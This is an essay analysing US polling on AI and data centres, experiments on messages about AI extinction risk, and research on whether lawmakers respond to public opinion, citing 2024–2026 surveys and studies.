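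Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both Democrats, won after making data centres a central part of their campaigns. Exit polls don't clearly show that this made the issue more important to voters. In Ohio, 55 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, as did 57 per cent in Texas, almost exactly the national figure. In Mississippi the share was 53 per cent. The Ohio and Texas campaigns may have changed which candidate these voters preferred without making more of them care about the issue, or the exit poll question may be too imprecise to detect a difference.

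### The TrueDot test

TrueDot, a polling company, tested how much of this apparent influence comes from the form of the question. On 29 October 2026, in a survey that OpenAI paid for, it divided a national sample of 1,952 registered voters into two random halves. Lundry describes the procedure:

1. TrueDot asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote. "A lot" or "some" was the answer of 57 per cent.
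2. It asked the second half whether candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote at all, yes or no.
3. Only those who said yes then had to say how much.
4. Of everyone in the second half, 33 per cent said that data centres influenced their vote.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 24-point gap. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points for simple random samples. The groups differed only by random variation and answered in the same survey, so the form of the question must have produced nearly all of the difference.

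Lundry's explanation is that people asked how much something mattered will give it some credit, but many will say it did not matter if they are first given an easy way to say so. The direct question implies that it had some influence. A voter who had never thought about a candidate's view of data centres may still choose "some" because it is a moderate answer and she thinks data centres are a problem.

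The lower figure may be too low, because some people say no to an opening question to avoid follow-up questions. Voters' accounts of their own motives are also unreliable, however the question is asked. Neither version of the question shows which way the issue influenced votes, since a few voters may have preferred candidates who welcomed data centres.

OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if politicians believe that voters hardly care about them. That is a reason to be careful with TrueDot's other results, such as the 3 per cent who named data centres as the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI's interest matters less for the test, because random assignment protects the comparison and the higher figure is also public.

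Answers to the different questions spread out widely. Napolitan News Service (2026), which surveyed 1,000 registered voters in May, also used a direct question, about how important candidates' views on data centres would be:

| Survey | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI and data centres are the most important issue | under 1% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres are the most important of 15 issues | 3% |
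| NBC, November | AI and data centres are a "crucial" factor | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service, May | Candidates' views on data centres are "very important" | 26% |
| TrueDot, October, yes-or-no question first | Data centres influence the vote | 33% |
| NBC, November | "Crucial" or "major" factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, October, direct question | "A lot" or "some" influence | 57% |
| Napolitan News Service, May | "Very" or "somewhat" important | 71% |

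The share of voters choosing the strongest rating varied less than the total, at about a quarter in both May and November, although the wording differed. The middle ratings make up most of the higher totals, and they are the easiest for people with no firm view to choose. A campaigner who says that most voters cast their ballots on AI is therefore relying on the least firm answers. It would be wrong to simply subtract 24 points from NBC's result, though, because NBC surveyed people who had voted and asked about AI as well as data centres.

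### Evidence that does not depend on stated motives

Vote intentions avoid the problem because researchers can check whether people near data centres changed their vote without asking them why. *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*, an analysis by *The Economist* that appears in Hindustan Times, matched almost 150,000 respondents to the magazine's weekly YouGov survey with their nearest data centre. Until May 2026, people living within two kilometres of a data centre intended to vote much as their demographics would predict. Then support for Democrats rose from 54 to 61 per cent among them, but only from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. Subtracting the national change leaves an effect of about 5 points.

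The analysis also found that about 17 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters who lived within two kilometres of a data centre now supported a Democrat, compared with 6 per cent of his voters elsewhere. Something else could have changed near data centres after May, and few Americans live that close to one. Still, a shift of this size could decide a close race, and it suggests that data centres did influence some of the voters who called them a factor.

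A survey of 1,000 adults in August is weaker evidence of the same kind. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that respondents who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have picked up their opposition from the party's campaign.

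### Electricity bills and AI itself

Both the October poll and the exit poll covered "AI and data centres" in a single question. A voter who worries about her electricity bill and one who fears human extinction would therefore give the same answer, even though their worries call for very different policies.

In a June 2026 poll of 4,531 people by Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos, 77 per cent feared that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. In the same poll, 57 per cent said they would oppose a data centre in their community (Reuters, 2026). When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23 per cent, followed by harm from AI and strain on the electricity grid at 15 per cent each, and water use at 13 per cent.

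The order of reasons changes when people answer in their own words. In the August survey, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and only 10 per cent utility costs. In the September New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, water and the environment also came first, at 32 per cent, and 18 per cent expressed distrust or dislike of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Utility bills may rank first mainly when pollsters offer them as an answer. Distrust of AI is more consistent, cited as a motive by 13 to 18 per cent in all three polls.

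Some groups view AI development more favourably than a data centre near their homes. In the CNBC poll, 55 per cent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29 per cent would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. Democrats' views on the two issues are more closely aligned. Eighty per cent opposed a nearby data centre in that poll, and three-quarters told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

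Across the electorate, views of AI and data centres are connected. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, called data centres a "lightning rod" for discontent about the buildings, unease about AI and hostility to corporations. He noted in CBS News' *New polling on data centers* that many people who don't live near a data centre now have opinions about them.

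Anton Leicht's warning that other grievances would take over a movement about AI fits this situation well. A politician can satisfy voters who worry about their bills by making data-centre companies pay for new power lines, as one Democratic candidate in Colorado proposed. That would not make AI systems safer, and it could help the companies, because neighbours whose bills stay low have one less reason to object. Opposition to data centres could slow AI by limiting the computing power available for training, but voters who would accept a data centre in the next state, or one that covers its own costs, have not asked for AI to be slowed.

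### Why wide agreement may not move politicians

Suppose that two candidates differ only on AI, and that a share *s* of voters will choose between them on that issue alone. If a share *p* of those voters want AI to slow down, the issue adds *s* × (2*p* − 1) to the lead of the candidate who agrees with them. The table gives that addition in percentage points for two levels of agreement, 64 per cent, as on the pace of AI, and 80 per cent, as on human control:

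| Voters who decide on AI alone | 64% want it slower | 80% want it slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 15.0 |

At a salience of 1 per cent, persuading another 16 per cent of voters to want slower AI gains the candidate about a third of a point. Raising salience from 1 to 10 per cent, without persuading anybody, gains two and a half points. Most people already agree, so outreach that only wins agreement would give politicians very little new reason to act, and it would need to make the people who agree care more about the issue.

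The example assumes that supporters and opponents of a slowdown care equally. If 80 per cent of voters want stricter rules but only 1 per cent of them vote on the issue, a candidate who sides with them gains 0.8 points. If 10 per cent of the remaining voters would vote against her because their jobs or investments depend on AI, she loses 2 points, so siding with the majority would lose her votes overall. A small group with much at stake can also give money and hire lobbyists, which is hard for a majority whose members express their support only in polls.

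Voters must also be able to tell the candidates apart on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. A voter who dislikes his AI policy but trusts neither party on the issue has no obvious way to vote against it, so she will probably vote based on the cost of living instead.

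Legislators can still act on AI when its salience is low, and low salience makes acting politically safer. A legislator who comes to believe in strict AI rules has little to fear from voters, most of whom already lean that way. Supporters of the inside strategy can reasonably see this as an opportunity. But at this level of salience, voters do not punish legislators who do nothing.

Politicians also have to guess what voters will care about next year. By August 2026 candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), although voters still ranked the issue near the bottom of their concerns two months later. The candidates may have expected it to rise, or noticed that it could tip a close race. Voters deciding a local ballot measure on data centres do not have to weigh the issue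 against inflation or the war in Iran. The side restricting data centres won almost all of these measures, though Americans had no comparable vote on superintelligence.

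## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Most Americans already want caution on AI, so outreach achieves more by making them care about the issue than by persuading them to agree. Polls cannot show whether a message does this, because people who have seen a campaign may differ in other ways from people who have not. Experiments can separate the message's effect from those differences. So far they suggest that reading about extinction for a few minutes makes people somewhat more concerned about it, but people say other themes would be more likely to make them act. Researchers know much less about what people do weeks later.

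### What a survey experiment can show

In a survey experiment on messages, researchers randomly assign each participant to read one of several messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. The effect of a message is its readers' average answer minus the average of the control group, who read nothing. As in TrueDot's test of two forms of a question, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow. If 3,000 people are split evenly among four groups and their answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.1 points.

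The result comes from people who were paid to read the message and answered minutes later. They may forget it within a week or hear a good counterargument. It is also much easier to say one would write to a representative than to do it. Researchers can reduce these problems by questioning participants again after several weeks and by offering them a real petition to sign. Evidence from environmental campaigns is a reason to insist on these checks. Bergquist and colleagues pooled more than 430 studies in 2023 and found that attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour raised it by 2 to 12 percentage points, with education among the least effective methods.

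Campaigners can also run experiments outside surveys. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial that Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters ran with the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK. They varied the wording and pictures of Facebook advertisements for local climate events, comparing an urgent instruction with a polite invitation, and reached over 350,000 users in three cities. The users saw the messages as ordinary advertisements and were not paid to read them.

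### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI companies complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

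Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risk, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

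The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines:

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
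| Immediate harms would matter | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest staying put. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

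Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, so it may have been due to chance. But half of the second sample was British and the third was entirely American, so there could still be a distraction effect in Britain. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms. In the third, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

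These experiments added extinction headlines to what people had already seen. A newspaper with limited space may print a story about extinction in place of one about biased software, and officials and donors also have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction headlines distract individual readers from documented harms, but notes that they do not settle whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

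The events of 2023 give some evidence on whether attention to extinction risk leads institutions to neglect AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of publicity about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

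Interest in every aspect of AI was growing in 2023, so nobody can say how much attention would have gone to bias without the warnings about extinction. But the record makes it hard to believe that those warnings caused a collapse in attention to present harms or in funding to address them.

### "From Catastrophic to Concrete"

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make a different complaint. They take the danger of extinction seriously but argue that talking about it does not get people to act. They name three psychological barriers:

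1. People avoid reminders of death and defend their existing beliefs when they receive one. The evidence comes from general research on fear of death, including studies of advertising and of conversations about cancer care.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three, but most people expect far less. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress therefore feel unrealistic. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people.
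3. People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Memory research supports the general claim. Films such as *The Terminator* supply pictures of a takeover, but they also make it look like fiction.

None of this research tested messages about AI. The paper concedes in its limitations section that applying the research to AI is "inferential", and it asks for controlled studies. Earlier, the paper is much more confident and suggests that much of the population may be constitutionally unable to engage with the message.

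The first two barriers also fit their recommendations poorly. They want campaigners to talk about children, and cite the strong public response to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, but those stories are also reminders of death. Forecasts of mass unemployment, like forecasts of a takeover, often depend on rapid growth in what AI can do. Only the third barrier is clearly a reason to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. Participants who read extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment also became more concerned about catastrophe, which is not what we would expect if people avoid reminders of death.

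The paper's data on public interest come from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply when newspapers reported deaths in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" rose much above zero only after the last of these reports.

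This comparison is between news of deaths and warnings from experts, so it reflects interest in a dramatic event as much as interest in a theme. Someone worried about extinction might also search for "superintelligence" or the name of a book. The paper calls the search data illustrative. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience a year later, so warnings of catastrophe can attract attention when an event accompanies them.

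All four authors work in advocacy or communication. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know from experience how campaigns work, but Seismic has an interest in finding that well-designed public campaigns succeed.

### Two rankings of themes

The paper's main original test is a ranking exercise that Seismic ran with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so the average respondent saw each message about three times. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take similar action.

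A simple way to score this kind of test is to subtract the number of times people pick a message as worst from the number of times they pick it as best, then divide by the number of times they see it. If 100 people see a message, and 40 call it the best and 15 call it the worst, it scores 0.25. Because people have to choose, they can't rate every message as important.

Jobs ranked first of the six themes, followed by children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

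The middling result for weapons of mass destruction fits poorly with the theory that people reject reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to current worries about global security. Another possible explanation is that people tolerate talk of mass death when they can picture the weapon.

Rankings show which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. If the best message made 6 per cent of people write to Congress and the worst made 5 per cent, the ranking could look the same as if the figures were 20 and 0. There was no control group, and nobody measured actions. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could skew its average. An unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled the mental health theme well below zero, and without it the average would have been about zero. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs,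 the winning theme, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem to politics.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to run a stronger test. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal for funds, it wrote that virtually no research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It proposed a randomised experiment that would record real actions as well as intentions. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, the harms scored as follows:

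| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that one seventh as many people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which text led people to sign. News also affected the answers. Participants wrote much more about children's safety during the week when coverage of sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

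Messages about jobs ranked first in the United States and well behind messages about the environment in Britain, but Seismic did not test an environmental message. Messages about extinction did badly in both countries, with two different methods, which is the strongest evidence against leading with extinction.

Extinction may rank low partly because people cannot see what they could do about it. Stanford's *4 key facts about what motivates climate action* reports a January 2026 study of messages that stressed both the effectiveness of climate action and its social and emotional benefits. The messages made people up to 30 per cent more willing to take steps like sharing a video or starting a conversation. If people respond similarly to messages about AI, a warning about extinction would work better if it included a useful action they could take.

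### Longer explanations

A single sentence can hardly explain why AI might cause extinction. Two studies gave people more time, but neither had a control group.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. The texts presented experts' concerns, the way AI systems pursue goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

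These figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. He didn't measure participants' concern before they read the text, but asked them afterwards how it had changed. TrueDot's test of questions about data centres showed that respondents readily report an influence when the wording of a question implies there was one. Wilson also had no control group reading about something else, which would have shown how many people report a change even without reading about AI risk.

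Wilson also misinterprets an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as a moderate impact on people's concern. It measures how much the effects of the four texts differed from one another, not how large those effects were. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study cannot show that the story about losing control worked best, although it had the highest average.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees the same questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about his book, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. The event lasted about an hour, and 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys.

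Their average estimate of the chance that AI development would lead to extinction or a similar loss of human power, if it continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The effect depended heavily on what people already knew:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
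|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits the idea that a full explanation can persuade newcomers, who are the main audience for outreach. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and they already put the risk near 50 per cent. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Two experts lowered their estimates, but two people are too few to show that knowledge makes people resistant.

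Neither study followed people up weeks later or recorded whether they wrote to anyone.

### Reach and cost

A campaign has to find its audience before it can persuade anyone. The number of extra actions it produces is roughly:

people reached × share who pay attention × increase in their chance of acting

A hypothetical advertisement costs $30,000 and reaches a million people. If 2 per cent of them pay attention, and the advertisement raises their chance of writing to a representative by 3 percentage points, it produces 600 extra letters at $50 each. The advertisement would look fifty times as effective in a survey where everyone reads it.

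Published figures for AI campaigns cover only parts of this formula. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 readers, or about $1.57 each for three minutes of attention, but he was paying for survey answers. MIRI's book cost more than it earned, but nobody has counted the actions it led to. MIRI also wants 100,000 pledges for a march on Washington. If its whole 2026 outreach budget of $3.2 million produced those pledges and nothing else, each pledge would cost $32.

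Videos and social media posts can reach many more people than a book, but a view may be only a glance while scrolling. Subscriber totals can also mislead. The video makers who appealed for a slowdown have 300 million subscribers combined, but many of those subscribers presumably follow several of them and are counted more than once. Books reach fewer people but can hold their attention for hours, and the talk at Harvard held its audience's attention for one hour. To compare costs properly, campaigners would have to count actions among people they reached and among similar people they did not reach.

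### Extinction first or everyday harms first

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to build public pressure over jobs and children, then turn it into rules that also limit larger dangers, including extinction. For example, a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy.

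Trippenbach and colleagues admit that lawmakers might satisfy the public with age limits on chatbots and leave the most advanced systems alone. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes protests against specific harms, such as facial recognition, as scattered, local and unconnected to the larger risks of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Anton Leicht that a movement narrowly focused on AI safety would be a mistake, but they see the everyday grievances he worries about as the best source of support.

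Turnout for protests and petitions gives some support to starting with local harms. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a London march by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, in its largest protest so far. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. However, signing is much easier than marching, and residents near a proposed data centre have a specific decision they can stop.

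The case for speaking of extinction first depends more on what campaigners want. A voter who has heard only about lost jobs has a reason to support retraining or a tax on AI companies, but neither would prevent superintelligence. Someone who wants a ban has to explain at some point why ordinary regulation is not enough. The duty to speak frankly is also a reason for campaigners who believe extinction is the main danger to mention more than jobs. The experiments modestly support this case, since extinction headlines raised concern without consistently lowering concern about other harms. But the experiments do not show that people who became more concerned would act.

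Different audiences may also need different approaches. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and identified a group it calls World Guardians, who vote and sign petitions more than most people. They worry more about future generations and the use of AI in war than about their own jobs, so a message about society as a whole might suit them better than one about employment. People who reject the extinction argument but worry about visible harms are more likely to join a campaign that starts with those harms.

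Campaigners could test the effect of message order by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, jobs, both in either order, or neither. They could then offer everyone a real chance to write to a representative, and question them again a month later. If 5 per cent wrote after one message and 7 per cent after another, the study would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The five groups would total 11,000 people, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

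## Whether lawmakers follow public opinion

A campaign that persuades people to write to their representatives achieves little unless the representatives then act differently. Political scientists use the term responsiveness for the degree to which policy or politicians' behaviour changes when public opinion changes. Studies of American politics find some responsiveness, mostly on issues that voters care about, but reach different conclusions about how much influence people on ordinary incomes have. Research on AI suggests that public interest can draw lawmakers' attention to the subject, but it has measured tweets, clicks and written comments rather than votes.

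### Whether average citizens have any influence

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, provide the best-known support for the descriptive claim that small groups decide policy. They studied 1,779 proposed changes in US policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal they recorded:

- how many people on middle incomes supported it
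- how many people at the 90th percentile of income supported it (about $146,000 a year for a household in 2012)
- how many powerful interest groups were for and against it
- whether the government adopted it within four years.

They then used regression to compare, in effect, proposals that had equal support from affluent people and interest groups but different levels of support from average citizens. The government was hardly more likely to adopt the proposals that average citizens preferred. By contrast, it adopted about 45 per cent of proposals that four in five affluent people supported, and only 18 per cent of those that one in five supported. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-based interest groups have little or none. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a mass movement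 on AI.

The main reply is that rich and middle-income citizens usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53 per cent of the time and middle-income citizens 47 per cent. Average citizens therefore get what they want almost as often as the affluent do. But this does not show that average citizens have influence, because a government that followed only the wishes of the rich would still give middle-income citizens what they want most of the time. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence".

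Omar Bashir, another critic, pointed out that the views of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in which proposals succeeded. With so much unexplained, and with average and affluent citizens holding such similar opinions, a regression can easily attribute one group's influence to the other. In a reply to critics on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page defended their conclusion and described it as a finding about Americans "who are less well off".

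In the same data, even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. A proposal can fail at many points in American government, so public opinion is better at preventing change than producing it. Companies are allowed to develop superintelligence unless a new law forbids it, so people who want a ban need the government to act. Opponents of federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, often need the government only to leave the law unchanged. The senators who struck down the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, for example, were keeping existing policy in place.

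### What lawmakers know about their constituents

A lawmaker who wants to follow public opinion has to know what it is. During a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether giving lawmakers this information changes their votes. They polled residents about a proposed tax rebate, then gave half of the 70 members of the state House, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted, so some of the others must have voted against their districts without knowing it.

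Politicians often misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked thousands of candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014 to estimate opinion in their districts. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were often wrong by 20 percentage points or more. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this is because conservative constituents contact politicians' offices more. If they are right, people who never contact their representatives have less influence on what those representatives think the public wants.

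These errors can be hard to correct. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought. The New Mexico legislators received a poll on one bill shortly before they had to vote on it, which may be why the poll affected them. A campaigner who sends every legislator a national poll about AI will probably get a result closer to Kalla and Porter's.

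Direct contact from voters can also change votes. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen state legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made the legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. At that rate, calls to 20 legislators might add two or three votes, which could decide a close vote. But no wealthy industry was fighting the anti-bullying bill, so calls might have less effect on a bill that one opposes.

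According to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians when they choose which issues to work on. Politically engaged supporters of the parties influence them most. That favours a campaign with a modest number of committed supporters over one that many people mildly agree with.

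### Five million tweets about AI

The most detailed study of whether the public leads Congress on AI, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), covers January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff collected 4,895,518 public messages on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles mentioning AI. He used lists of keywords to identify messages about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition between countries. A message could belong to several themes or to none.

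Schiff first compared the weekly totals for each pair of groups using ARIMA, a method that allows for trends and for busy weeks tending to follow one another. It shows whether Congress tweeted more than expected in the same weeks as the public did. The table gives the rise in congressional tweets that went with a large weekly rise (one standard deviation) in public tweets. The last column is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed.

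| Theme | Share of public tweets | Share of congressional tweets | Rise in congressional tweets | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation and the economy | 19% | 28% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| International competition | 4% | 13% | 3.7% | 73.3% |

The 22.4 per cent rise equals about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. In the other direction, a large rise in congressional tweets went with only 2.4 per cent more tweets from the public.

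Because this comparison looks at both groups in the same week, it can't show who moved first. For that Schiff used vector autoregression, which predicts each group's messages from what all three groups wrote in the previous two weeks. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

congress(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁ × congress(*t* − 1) + *b*₂ × congress(*t* − 2) + *c*₁ × public(*t* − 1) + *c*₂ × public(*t* − 2) + *d*₁ × press(*t* − 1) + *d*₂ × press(*t* − 2) + error

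Here *t* is the current week. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are zero, what the public wrote earlier does not help predict what Congress writes now. Schiff found that the public's earlier messages did help, for AI in general and for its economic side, but not clearly for ethics or competition. Public messages accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention to AI, and Congress had no such effect on the public.

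This shows the order of events but not their cause. Suppose a newspaper reports on Friday that police arrested the wrong man because of facial recognition software. Thousands of people tweet about it that evening, while congressional offices take until the next week to approve a statement. The public would come first in the data even if no member of Congress had read the tweets. Including the New York Times in the equation removes part of this problem, but it misses some events that might interest both groups. Schiff says that his methods give only limited support to claims about causes.

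Three years of rather few congressional tweets were not enough to establish whether the public's ethical concerns about AI influence Congress. Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, but the estimate for ethics is positive, and chance could easily explain the gap between 13.1 and 20.2 per cent.

During those years, the share of AI tweets about ethics grew from almost none to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 among the public. Something other than a surge of public tweets must have caused most of the growth in Congress. Academics, advocacy groups and journalists are likely candidates. The study did not test whether they were responsible, but if they were, it would be a success for an inside strategy.

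People who put #AI in their tweets are not typical voters either. Many presumably work with the technology or sell it, which might explain their interest in innovation. The difference between these users and typical voters may also help reconcile Schiff's result with a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues. That study found that Congress did not follow the general public but did, to a modest degree, follow more attentive groups, such as each party's supporters. All these tweets also date from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had an opinion on AI.

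Congress can attend to an issue without giving the public a part in the decisions. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Schiff examined 63 documents on AI strategy that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Nearly all called for public participation, but when they made concrete recommendations about whom to involve, most named experts from industry or government.

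### Emails to every state legislator

Unlike studies of tweets, experiments can show causation. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email nearly all state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails. Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one stressing competition and the other ethics.

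The researchers measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI policy. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. In a later summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff gave the figure for stories as 30 per cent. By either figure, stories worked at least as well as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as those about economic competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

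These percentages are relative increases. If 10 per cent of the control offices engaged, a 34 per cent increase would bring the share to 13.4 per cent; if 2 per cent did, it would be about 2.7 per cent. A click may also come from a legislator's assistant, and it does not commit anyone to supporting a bill. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could even undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

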